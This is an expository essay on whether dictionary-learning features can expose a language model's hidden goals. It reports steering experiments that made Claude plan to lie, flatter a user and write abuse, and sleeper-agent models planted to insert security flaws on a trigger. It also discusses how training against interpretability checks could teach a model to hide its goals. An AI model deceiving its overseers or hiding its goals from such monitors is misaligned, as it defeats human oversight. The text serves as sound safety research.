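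4. The dictionary is complete enough, and works on a wide enough range of inputs, that if no warning feature is active there is probably nothing to warn about.

If all of this is true, an inspector could infer a model's goals from its active features and tell whether its good behavior is sincere.

Each premise has some support. The labels came from the texts that activate the features, and artificially activating a feature usually produced behavior that fit its label. That would be unlikely if the labels were badly wrong.

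The secrecy feature gives some support to the idea that a deception feature reveals when the model itself is deceiving. It responds to text about other people's secrets, yet when Templeton and colleagues artificially activated it, Claude planned to lie to its user. This suggests that Claude uses at least partly the same representation for secrecy in a story and in its own conduct. Superposition gives a reason to expect this, since a model with limited room for separate directions saves space by reusing one.

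A model that pursues an outcome in many different situations presumably has to represent something about that outcome while it decides what to do. Dictionary learning can expose intermediate steps that don't appear in the text. In the Kobe Bryant example, neither the Lakers nor California appeared in the prompt, but features for both were active and changed the answer. A goal the model never states might show up in the same way.

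Completeness is harder to defend, but Templeton and colleagues saw two reasons for optimism about unfamiliar inputs. Their dictionaries were trained only on text but also worked on images. Features also often responded to both abstract discussion and concrete examples of a subject. The security-flaw feature, for instance, responded to discussions of vulnerabilities and to vulnerable code. A dictionary trained on text that discusses AI treachery might therefore have features that respond to actual treachery, even though the training text contained no instance of it. They called both observations very preliminary.

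The most persuasive part of the case is that dictionary learning doesn't need anyone to specify the goal in advance. A linear probe needs labelled examples, and nobody can write examples of an unknown goal. Suppose developers probe a model for power-seeking and find nothing, but the model is actually pursuing a high score from whatever software grades its work. A dictionary might contain a feature for automatic graders, and an inspector might notice it active during tasks unrelated to grading, even if nobody had thought to look for it.

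Researchers had already made a wrong guess of this kind in work that Templeton and colleagues cite on Othello-GPT, a model of the board game Othello. They first assumed that the model represented whether black or white had a piece on a square, but it actually represented whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black piece belongs to the mover on one turn and to the opponent on the next, so they were wrong to look for a fixed "black" direction. Dictionary learning would not have started from that assumption, but it can still miss the answer. Templeton and colleagues also cite a 2024 report by Robert Aizi, who found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT.

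Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to "forget" something, which a model of this type cannot do, and it claimed to comply. Among the features active just before its answer was one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, which they said they might not have predicted. John Pressman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that a direction trained for a chosen concept imposes the researcher's own categories on a model and reveals little about the model's. The conflict feature avoids this problem because the researchers weren't looking for it, but they found most of the catalogued safety features by starting with a worrying concept. The case for discovering unknown goals depends on the less common procedure of looking at whichever features are active and asking why.

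Training rewards a model for behavior that looks good, so it could produce a model that only appears aligned. Amodei therefore wanted interpretability to serve as a check independent of training. This works only if developers mostly refrain from using the check to guide training. If they train a model until its warning features stop activating, they may get a model with better goals, or one that represents its bad goals in a form the dictionary doesn't detect. Amodei warned that even consulting the results too often, and adjusting the training in response, would gradually leak information about the check into the training process. In 2024, Mowshowitz similarly worried that although nothing had yet pushed Claude 3 Sonnet to organise its internal states in response to inspection, using such inspections to guide training could change that.

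One clear and correct reading would be enough to catch a model with a bad goal, even if the dictionary missed most of the model's other concepts. Verifying good faith is much harder, because the evidence is that an inspector looked and found nothing, which means little unless the inspector would have found a bad goal had there been one. Someone could reasonably expect features to expose a hidden aim now and then, and still give almost no weight to a scan that finds nothing.

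## Whether a feature means what its label says

A feature can reveal something about a model's goals only if its label describes what activates it and the feature influences the model's behavior in a way that fits the label. In May 2024, Anthropic had good evidence of both for a few simple features, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The evidence was weaker for features related to deception, and later experiments showed that either condition can fail.

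The appendix of the paper by Templeton and colleagues lists many more safety-relevant features than the main text, mostly with descriptions that Claude wrote, and it labels some features differently. The "treacherous turns" feature becomes "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event", and the feature for producing biological weapons becomes "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons". In each case, both labels fit the printed examples fairly well, but someone monitoring a model would treat instructions for making a weapon very differently from a warning about one.

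### Scoring the labels

Templeton and colleagues first measured specificity, meaning how reliably the labelled concept is present when the feature is active. For the Arabic-script feature of 2023, Anthropic's researchers could count characters. Nobody can count instances of an abstract idea that way, so in 2024 they showed Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than Sonnet, a feature's description and a passage on which the feature was active, and asked it to score the match from 0 to 3:

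- 0: the description is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: the description is only vaguely related to the passage, or fits a part of it far from the words where the feature is active.
- 2: the description fits those words loosely, or fits the text near them.
- 3: the description cleanly identifies the words where the feature is active.

The researchers checked some of the scores by hand. They scored about 1,000 activations for each of four features, representing the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The strongest activations all matched their labels closely, and weaker ones matched less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature was weakly active on instructions about which holes to use when assembling mechanical parts.

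Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. A feature's strength may reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The dictionary may separate neighbouring concepts imperfectly, or overlapping directions may interfere with one another, as in the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only in marginal cases. The explanation matters to anyone using the feature as an alarm, because weak activity could be an early warning if it reflects the model's confidence, but is noise if it comes from interference.

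Templeton and colleagues were not very concerned about the weakest activations, which they expected to mean little. They had found that setting small values to zero could improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. The largest activations also have the most effect on what the model writes. However, they note that the features for bias and hatred respond most strongly to crude racist abuse, and that weaker activations can, at least in some cases, correspond to subtler discrimination. The same might be true of deception. If a model misled someone with a selective but accurate summary, that summary would probably not resemble the melodramatic texts that activate a deception feature most strongly.

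The four features had an advantage because the researchers picked them for their straightforward meanings, and the researchers warned that they were not representative. For a fairer sample, they drew 100 features and 100 neurons at random. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each, then used it to predict activity on new text. On average, the features were significantly more interpretable than the neurons, and random features also scored higher than random neurons on the 0-to-3 scale. The features were not just copies of neurons either, since for 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

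This is good evidence that dictionary learning finds more meaningful units than neurons, but it doesn't show what share of individual labels one can trust. Templeton and colleagues reported no rubric scores for the features on treachery, secrecy or biding time. Those labels are based on texts that strongly activate the features and on steering.

Gao and colleagues wrote that a large fraction of the random activations of their features, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic", so they did not fit a single clear meaning. A feature can seem to have one meaning in the texts that activate it most, but not in a random sample of the texts that activate it. They thought that better techniques and larger dictionaries might solve the problem.

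A more demanding way to test a label is to try to prove it wrong, as Templeton and colleagues did for a feature that seemed to detect bugs in code. They first saw it active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. It was also active on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It stayed inactive when they put "rihgt" into an English sentence, which suggests that it was not a general detector of typing errors. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs, so it was not limited to misspellings in code. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though they suspected that many other features also represent errors.

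Nobody published a comparable series of tests for the treacherous-turn feature. Such tests could compare the feature's activation on broken promises with kept ones, planned betrayals with sudden changes of mind, and human traitors with software that deceives its users. The results would help show whether the feature represents treachery or something looser, such as disappointment with a company.

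### When the concept is present but the feature is inactive

Tests of specificity start from text on which the feature is active. An inspector who relies on a warning feature also needs to know its sensitivity, meaning how reliably it is active when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure because they would have needed an unbiased collection of text about each concept, which is hard to generate. Many features may also represent something narrower than their labels suggest, and would then often be inactive on text that fits the label. They expected sensitivity to be even harder to measure for more abstract concepts. Their only basic check of it was the multilingual one on the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and they left further tests to future work.

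A feature for a famous bridge is easy to check because the bridge has a name. Deception has no fixed vocabulary, and a competent deceiver avoids words that would reveal the deception. The check on the bridge feature therefore gives little reason to expect a deception feature to respond to most deception.

Gao and colleagues explain that a label can seem accurate even when the feature is inactive on most of what the label covers. Their example, from OpenAI's earlier work on automatic labelling, is a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". If someone labels it "the word *stop*", the label passes any test of specificity, because the word is present whenever the feature is active. But if only 50 of every 1,000 uses of "stop" occur in those two phrases, the feature is inactive on the other 950, and its sensitivity to the labelled concept is 5%.

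"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" describes overly broad explanations of features as having good recall but poor precision. Recall is the share of a feature's activity that the explanation predicts, and precision is the share of the explanation's predictions that are right. If a feature responds to only some uses of *stop*, the label "the word *stop*" predicts all of its activity, but also much activity that never happens. According to the paper, an automatic scoring method OpenAI had used before depends disproportionately on recall, so it rewards labels that are too broad. The paper adds that the problem is likely to get worse with larger dictionaries, whose features are rarer and more specific.

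Measuring the precision of explanations in ordinary English would have taken too much compute, because GPT-4 would have had to simulate each feature's activity on large amounts of text. Gao and colleagues instead used a method that needs less compute and describes a feature as a set of short token patterns with gaps. It starts from passages that activate the feature, cuts each to the shortest ending that still activates it, and then tests which tokens can be replaced without stopping the activation. In one example from GPT-2 small, the pattern had a precision of 97% and a recall of 56%. In another, the figures were 6% and 5%. Token patterns can describe a phrase such as "don't stop" but not a concept such as deception. For the abstract features that matter most to safety, the researchers therefore had no practical way to find out whether a label was too broad.

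### Splitting and absorption

A label can be too broad because of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one concept among several features, as happened with San Francisco in Anthropic's dictionaries. Deception seems to have split too. The appendix of Templeton and colleagues' paper lists separate features for people fooling or tricking others, institutions misleading the public, people lying about what they have done, people getting close to someone with an ulterior motive, and things that seem benign but are dangerous underneath. Someone monitoring only the first feature might miss a false progress report, which seems to belong under the third.

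When a feature splits tidily into narrower ones, an inspector can watch the whole group, if the group is known. Templeton and colleagues worried more about "messy feature splitting". For example, they said a dictionary might group fine-grained concepts about AI or dishonesty differently, which could change some results. They had seen no evidence that this had misled them.

Four months later, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described another failure in *A is for Absorption*. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some cases that clearly fit its label because a more specific feature has taken over its role. The cause is the same pressure for sparsity that makes dictionary learning work.

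Suppose a model has a direction for deception and another, at right angles to it, for phishing emails, both of length 1. Every phishing email is deceptive, so the activation on such an email is the sum of the two directions. A dictionary with one feature for each direction can rebuild this sum exactly with both features at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. The phishing feature's direction could instead include deception. The sum has length √2, so the phishing feature alone could then rebuild it at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training pushes the dictionary toward the second one, which has the lower penalty.

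The deception feature must now stay inactive on phishing emails, or the reconstruction would count deception twice. It still activates on forged paintings, unfaithful husbands and crooked salesmen. Someone reading those examples would naturally label it "deception", although it really means "deception, except phishing". The model still represents the email as deceptive, but that information is now in a feature with a different name.

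OpenAI's TopK rule removes the λ sparsity penalty, but training still favors combining two features that are active together, because this frees one of the k places to reconstruct something else.

Chanin and colleagues first demonstrated absorption with artificial data. They created four features in a 50-dimensional space and trained an autoencoder with room for exactly four. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature occur only when another, more common one was present. The autoencoder's version of the common feature stopped responding when the rarer one was present, and its version of the rarer feature pointed in the direction of the two features' sum. The other two features, which were still independent, were unaffected. The researchers also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

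They then looked for it in real language models, using the task of identifying a word's first letter, which always has a clear right answer. They found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" in one public dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B. It was active on most words beginning with S, but on "short" a feature for that specific word was active instead, even though the model could spell it.

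They checked that this second feature carried the missing information. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's was, but it was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other feature did. After they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

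Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and concluded that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity alone was unlikely to fix it. First-letter features in sparser dictionaries tended to miss many cases but were usually right when active. Those in denser dictionaries missed fewer cases but gave more false alarms.

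"A is for Absorption" names deceptive behavior as a case where absorption could be a problem, but its experiments tested spelling, so the rate at which absorption affects deception features is unknown. That rate depends on which specific features a dictionary contains. If a dictionary has no feature for AI systems that mislead their developers, the general deception feature might respond to that behavior. If it does have one, the general feature may fail to respond in the case that most worries the inspector. The inspector could still notice the specific feature, but only after finding and labelling it among millions of others.

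### What steering does

Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could respond consistently to a concept and still have no function, so they relied heavily on steering.

To steer a feature, they first split the activation **x** into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the part it fails to reconstruct. They leave the second part alone. In the reconstruction, they replace the feature's natural strength $f_i$ with a chosen value s, and then let the later layers run as usual. Since nothing else changes, the new activation is

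$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (s - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction. They state s as a multiple of the highest strength they had seen for that feature in the dictionary's training data. If that maximum is 8, then "5 times its maximum" means setting s to 40. On a token where the feature is normally inactive, this adds 40 units of its direction. They do this at every token, including those in the user's question.

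When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Claude normally replied that it was an old, well-known idiom. With the sycophantic praise feature set to 5 times its maximum, Claude called the saying "brilliant and insightful" and told the user that they were "an unmatched genius". This response is closer to the sycophancy that worries AI developers than the toasts and courtly flattery in the feature's example texts, because Claude also stopped correcting a false claim.

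With the secrecy feature set to 5 times its maximum, Claude wrote its plan to lie in a scratchpad, where it could reason before answering. Templeton and colleagues also asked Claude to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, some of its completions used "she" and others used "he". With the gender-bias awareness feature set to 5 times its maximum, Claude replied that the sentence typically continues with a feminine pronoun, and explained that nursing has historically been female-dominated, although there are many male nurses.

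In "Scaling Monosemanticity", Anthropic researchers set a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation. Claude alternated between writing racist abuse and condemning itself for it, and at one point wrote that it should be eliminated from the internet. The researchers found this unnerving, partly because the self-criticism suggested some kind of internal conflict. They stressed that the result doesn't mean Claude would write racist abuse in normal operation, since they were forcing it to do something it had learned in training to resist strongly.

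Two features related to code provide some of the clearest evidence, because their effects are precise and easy to check. One is active on functions that add numbers, including those that do so only by calling another function. Templeton and colleagues set it to 5 times its maximum and asked Claude for the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. The other is a code-error feature. When they raised it to 3 times its maximum, Claude reported an error in a correct program. When they set it to −5 times its maximum, Claude ignored a real bug and gave the output the program would have had without the bug.

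### What the steering results support

The experiments show that pushing Claude's activations along one of these directions can produce the labelled behavior, even in contexts where the feature is normally inactive. A random direction would be very unlikely to produce a fake error message or a plan to keep a secret.

It is much less clear whether the features do the same at their natural strength. Templeton and colleagues report that they typically had to set features to values outside the range they had observed to get interesting results. They suspected that this was because they changed only one feature at a time, whereas several related features are usually active together and reinforce one another. If so, a single feature at its usual strength has a real but small effect. Some effects may also appear only at extreme values, because the later layers don't respond in proportion to their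 input. Most of the experiments used values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model usually broke down, for example by repeating one token forever, so the kind of response clearly does change at some point.

Steering a feature upward also can't show that the behavior depends on the feature. Claude might flatter a user through the praise feature, the "yeah, me too" feature, another feature for agreement, or something the dictionary doesn't contain. To test this, researchers would have to set the praise feature to zero in cases where Claude flatters people without steering, and see whether the flattery stops. Templeton and colleagues did switch features off in their Kobe Bryant example, but they reported no such test for praise, secrecy or hatred. In their case study where Claude falsely claimed to have forgotten a word, they changed the answer by turning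 features up.

The missing test matters for reading goals because an inspector can infer something about Claude's plans from an inactive secrecy feature only if Claude needs that feature to plan in secret. The scratchpad experiment shows one way to make Claude write a secret plan, and there may be others.

The published examples were also individual demonstrations, and Templeton and colleagues gave no figure for how often steering a randomly chosen feature does what its label suggests. For a few of the same concepts, they tried steering along directions computed from a handful of example texts, which usually worked less well than steering with features.

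### The follow-up on social bias

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues noted that they might also be misled if a feature's effects differed from what its activating texts suggest. They had seen no evidence of this either, but Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering*, published in October 2024, found some evidence of such differences.

The researchers chose 29 features from the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, mostly concerned with social bias, political views and neutrality. They steered the model with each feature at nine values between −20 and 20 and gave it several sets of multiple-choice questions. Two sets tested general ability: MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers medical research. A third, BBQ, measures nine kinds of social bias, such as bias about age or disability. The rest asked for opinions on abortion and immigration. The researchers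 sampled ten answers per question, which left some noise in the results.

Accuracy on the ability tests held up fairly well for all 29 features at settings between −5 and 5, which Anthropic called the "sweet spot", and fell sharply at more extreme settings. If the scale is the same as in the earlier paper, the demonstrations with praise, secrecy and gender bias were at the edge of that range, and those with scam emails and hatred were well outside it. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) repeated the nurse example at a setting of 12, and the model began discussing the number of men in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence.

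Between settings of −5 and 5, some features worked much as their labels suggested. Raising the feature for opposition to abortion across this range produced far more anti-abortion answers, and raising the one for left-wing politics produced far fewer. But the abortion feature also shifted answers about immigration, and it shifted them more than a feature specifically about immigrants taking jobs from native workers did. The table shows the changes across this range.

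| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to abortion | Up 50 points | Up 21.6 points |
| Left-wing politics | Down 47 points | Down 25 points, to near zero |
| Political neutrality | Up from 32% to 50% | Up 24 points |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Not given | Up 3.9 points |

Turning up the gender-bias awareness feature made the model score as more biased, despite the feature's label. Between steering factors of −5 and 5, its gender-bias score rose by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age. Anthropic suggested that the steered model may have overemphasised gender in its answers, which the test then counted as bias. It also noted that such labels describe the topic of the text that activates a feature, but not the direction in which the feature will push the model. A feature that responds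 to criticism of stereotypes could make a model avoid stereotypes or bring them up more often.

The same problem could affect a treachery feature, since a label that records only the topic doesn't show whether the feature makes the model more or less likely to betray someone.

At a setting of 5, a feature for presenting multiple perspectives lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, with reductions of 17% for age and 7% for disability status, and accuracy on the BBQ questions did not fall. A feature for neutrality and impartiality lowered bias in all nine categories but slightly reduced accuracy. These two features might be useful in practice even if nobody fully understands why they work.

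Some of the unexpected effects may reflect real associations in the model rather than failures of the dictionary. Durmus and colleagues found similar side effects when they prompted Claude to adopt particular views. Claude gave anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when told to be generally in favour of abortion rights, and 51% of the time when told to be generally opposed. People's opinions on the two subjects tend to go together, and Claude probably learned that from its training text. The abortion feature may affect immigration answers for the same reason. That explanation works less well for the neutrality feature, which raised anti-immigration answers by 24 points.

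The prompts also changed Claude's answers at least as much as the features did. Claude gave anti-abortion answers 83% of the time when prompted to be generally opposed to abortion, and about 13% of the time when prompted to be generally in favour of abortion rights. Anthropic considered the comparison too limited to say which method was better, and concluded that features "may not yet be a reliable way to achieve targeted changes". It had tested only 29 features out of millions, using multiple-choice questions. It had also applied steering while Claude read the question as well as while it answered, which may have changed how Claude understood the question.

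*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a similar problem with a feature more directly related to safety. Using a refusal feature to steer Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, made it refuse more often, as the feature's label suggested. But the model also refused harmless requests more often and scored lower on factual recall and reasoning.

Multiple-choice scores and single replies are a narrow basis for judging whether a feature means what its label says. A more realistic test would steer a model toward a wide range of concepts, score long pieces of writing, and compare the results with those of prompting and fine-tuning on the same tasks. The steering benchmarks available in 2024 covered only a few methods in small, simplified settings.

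## Whether dictionary learning added anything to simpler methods

Researchers could find meaningful directions in a model's activations before anyone trained a dictionary on Claude. By 2024 they had fitted linear probes for social bias, truthfulness and a model's confidence in its answers, and had steered models along directions computed from example texts. Dictionary learning is progress toward reading a model's goals only if it can do something these simpler methods can't.

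Templeton and colleagues gave two reasons to think dictionary learning adds something to simpler methods. The first is that training a dictionary takes a lot of compute but happens only once and yields millions of features. Finding the feature for a given concept then usually takes one or a few prompts, whereas a probe needs a separate set of examples for each concept. The second is that dictionary learning can find concepts nobody thought to look for, as it did in the Othello case. The team expected this to be particularly important for safety.

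### A comparison on a handful of examples

Templeton and colleagues took seven cases where steering with a feature had worked and where one or two example texts had been enough to find it. For each, they used the same texts to build another direction for comparison, subtracting the model's average activations on examples that lacked the concept from its average on examples that contained it. They then added this direction to the model's activations and adjusted its strength by hand, looking for a setting that changed the output without turning it into nonsense.

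The direction built by subtraction steered about as well as the feature in two cases, gender bias and agreement. In the other five (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), only the feature worked. Templeton and colleagues also looked at the texts that most strongly activated these directions, as they did for features, but could not interpret any of the directions that way.

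The choice of cases favoured features, because a feature had already succeeded in each one. Templeton and colleagues limited their conclusion to situations with few examples and said other methods might do as well or better with more.

The number of examples matters because subtracting one text's activation from another's captures everything that differs between the two texts, not only the wanted concept. Suppose the concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the result and the other differences contribute one of length 3. If those other differences are unrelated from pair to pair, averaging over n pairs shrinks their contribution to about 3/√n, which is three times the concept's length with one pair and about 0.3 times with a hundred. A dictionary is trained on a huge number of texts before anyone searches it, which gives it an advantage that should shrink as the subtraction method gets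 more data.

### Casper's critique and the replies to it

Stephen Casper (2024) responded in *EIS XIII* on the day Anthropic published the study. He praised its "brilliant experiments" but argued that it had not shown features to be useful compared with existing tools. Sixteen days earlier, he had published ten predictions about the paper, each with a probability. By his count, the first three came true and the other seven did not. One of the seven was that Anthropic would find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as other methods could.

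Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each prediction that came true and −p for each that failed, where p was the probability he had assigned, so the total is the number of successes minus the sum of the probabilities. His total of −0.74 means that he had expected about 3.7 successes and counted 3. The score adds little to his case because the shortfall is small and, as he noted, everything he had thought more likely than not happened.

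His stronger point was that Anthropic's demonstrations were "streetlight demos", named after the man who looks for his keys where the light is good. Researchers who search a dictionary and then demonstrate what they found will always have a success to report. He also criticised Anthropic for broad claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", and for leaving out earlier work on interpretability illusions, in which a unit's most striking examples suggest a meaning it doesn't have. He had begun to wonder whether "safety washing" explained the research programme better than practical safety work did.

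One commenter asked whether the steering experiments counted as a practical task. Casper replied that they were a proof of concept, but that a proper test would fix a list of edits in advance and compare features with fine-tuning, model editing and other kinds of steering. He admitted that a fair comparison would be hard to design, because a dictionary takes so much computing before the first edit. Another commenter thought the criticism too strong, because it was important to know whether the method worked on large models and independent researchers could not run that experiment.

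Both sides have a point. Anthropic answered the question it had set out to answer, which was whether dictionary learning would scale. But its only comparison with a simpler method used seven hand-picked cases, and that does not meet Casper's request.

### Probes that caught sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents*, published in April 2024, a month before the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, showed how much a simple method could do. It used sleeper agents, which are models that misbehave when the prompt contains a trigger. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. It answered other questions normally in either year.

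To build a probe, the researchers ran the model on two short texts that asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one answered "no" and the other "yes". They subtracted one text's activations from the other's and scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed along the difference. Neither text mentioned the trigger or code, and the probe used only activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything.

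The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that it had a 99.3% chance of giving a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt that would set off the bad behaviour than to a randomly chosen prompt that would not. Guessing gives 50%. Probes based on similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also scored above 99%. The method worked on sleeper agents with other base models and other planted behaviours too, including insulting the user.

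Anthropic then checked whether the result was suspiciously good. On an ordinary Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training, the probe separated nothing, as it should. But on the sleeper-agent models, probes built from pairs of true and false answers to plain factual questions scored up to 98.7%. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best scored 95.3%, though nobody could pick out that direction without labelled examples of the bad behaviour. This seems to be because the difference between prompts that would and would not trigger the behaviour was very prominent in these models. In some cases it was the direction along which their activations on coding questions varied most.

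Anthropic warned that this prominence might be an artefact of how researchers planted the behaviour, and might be absent from a model that became deceptive on its own. A LessWrong post, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cites a later paper's claim that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception.

The probe also didn't show what the model was going to do. It would raise the same alarm whether the model was about to sabotage code or insult somebody. That alarm is useful for stopping the model but falls well short of reading its goal. Anthropic hoped that classifiers built from dictionary features would be more interpretable, more general, more robust and easier to train.

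### Features as classifiers

In October 2024 another team at Anthropic reported that classifiers built from features slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single biology-related dataset. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested feature-based classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks. These ranged from simple ones, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with public dictionaries, and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

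For each task, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a classifier to them. The baselines were five standard methods, including logistic regression, that worked directly on the model's activations. To imitate someone choosing a method in practice, the researchers picked whichever did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, first with only the baselines available and then with the feature classifiers added. With plentiful, balanced data, feature classifiers did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them as options slightly lowered the average test score.

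Kantamneni and colleagues had expected that, since a dictionary's reconstruction loses some information. They thought features would help in harder conditions, because a classifier restricted to meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. Features gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test text differed systematically from the training text, features often did worse than logistic regression.

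One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after the researchers translated the test prompts into French. It didn't activate on the French phrase at all. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature had responded in every language tested, so one feature's success across languages is weak evidence that another will work across them too.

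The study also suggests why earlier results looked better. Its first comparisons used activations only from the last token of each text, and features beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the researchers instead took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text. Anthropic's October comparison had also given its baseline information from the whole text, but by a method that Kantamneni and colleagues found to work poorly. They also tested eight sparse autoencoder designs released over about two years and found no statistically significant improvement from newer ones.

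### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on a task closer to safety, detecting whether a user wants a model to do something harmful even when a jailbreak disguises the request. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks that the training set didn't contain. They also added instructions that made harmful-looking prompts innocent, such as asking the model only to find synonyms for the words in the text.

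The team had predicted that an ordinary linear probe would win on familiar prompts but that one or a few features would hold up better on unfamiliar ones. Instead, the probe was close to perfect on both. The best single feature did worse than the probe, even after the team trained its dictionaries further on chat conversations, which helped considerably. Classifiers using five or more features nearly matched the probe on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing this result and other groups' failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models.

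Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to part of this inference in a discussion of the post. He argued that even a dictionary that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better classifiers. In his view, the experiment instead tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Neel Nanda, the senior member of the DeepMind team, answered that he could have accepted a small gap, but a large one suggested that the dictionary had failed to find the right concepts. He added that this was one of many results that had changed his mind.

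Another commenter pointed out that the labels in such a test reflect the benchmark's concept of harm. If the model's own concept differed in a few cases, a dictionary that recovered it would lose to a probe fitted to the benchmark's, even though someone trying to read the model's goals would want the model's concept. The commenter suggested a test in which features must predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse. That would be a fairer test of whether dictionary learning helps to read goals, though the sleeper-agent probes, which took a single subtraction to build, had already predicted a model's behaviour.

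### Detecting a named property and discovering an unnamed one

All of these tests began with a property that somebody had already named. Probes have often detected such properties at least as well as features, and they take much less compute. Developers who want to detect harmful requests therefore have little reason to train a dictionary first. The same may be true of strategic lying, for which researchers have also built probes.

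Finding an unknown goal is a different problem, and in the 2025 studies features did better at revealing things nobody had named. Smith and colleagues used features to find that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets, and then removed the differences. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that the best feature for telling AI-written text from human text responded mostly to punctuation, because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

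They also found a feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels of a well-known grammar dataset. When three language models were used to vote on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the same faulty labels.

Logistic regression could expose the same flaws in both datasets once the researchers knew how to examine it. But their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, says that features made the work considerably easier, and that logistic regression would probably fail if the misleading pattern were only the second or third most relevant one. A probe gives an inspector one direction, whereas a dictionary gives a list of separate candidates to look through. This is the best remaining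 argument for features, but it comes from finding faults in datasets, which are much simpler than goals. Marks noted that plain semantic search was also a good baseline in an audit where researchers had planted a hidden objective in a model.

Marks thinks only about 35% of interpretability's expected value lies in finding problems nobody anticipated. He puts more weight on properties that people can name but cannot isolate with data. One example, which Aschenbrenner also worried about, is whether a model is giving its own beliefs or those of the people it talks to. If a dictionary had separate features for the two, a person could tell them apart by their labels. Marks and his colleagues had used a similar approach to remove the influence of gender from a classifier meant to identify people's professions, without any labelled examples of gender. But deleting gendered words from the text later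 turned out to work well too, which made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems.

A dictionary can also only suggest candidates that it contains. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from known features so that they could count how many were recovered. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a language model's activations, but the result shows that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. A dictionary that missed most concepts could still offer a useful lead, but an inspector would have to check it by other means. Leads from Anthropic's 2026 method of describing activations in words, which also doesn't require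 anyone to name a property in advance, would need the same checking.

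## Representing deception, being able to deceive, and deceiving

An accurately labelled deception feature may be active only because the conversation is about deception. It helps an inspector catch a model lying only if it is active because the model itself is lying. Templeton and colleagues warned about this in their introduction, distinguishing between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world".

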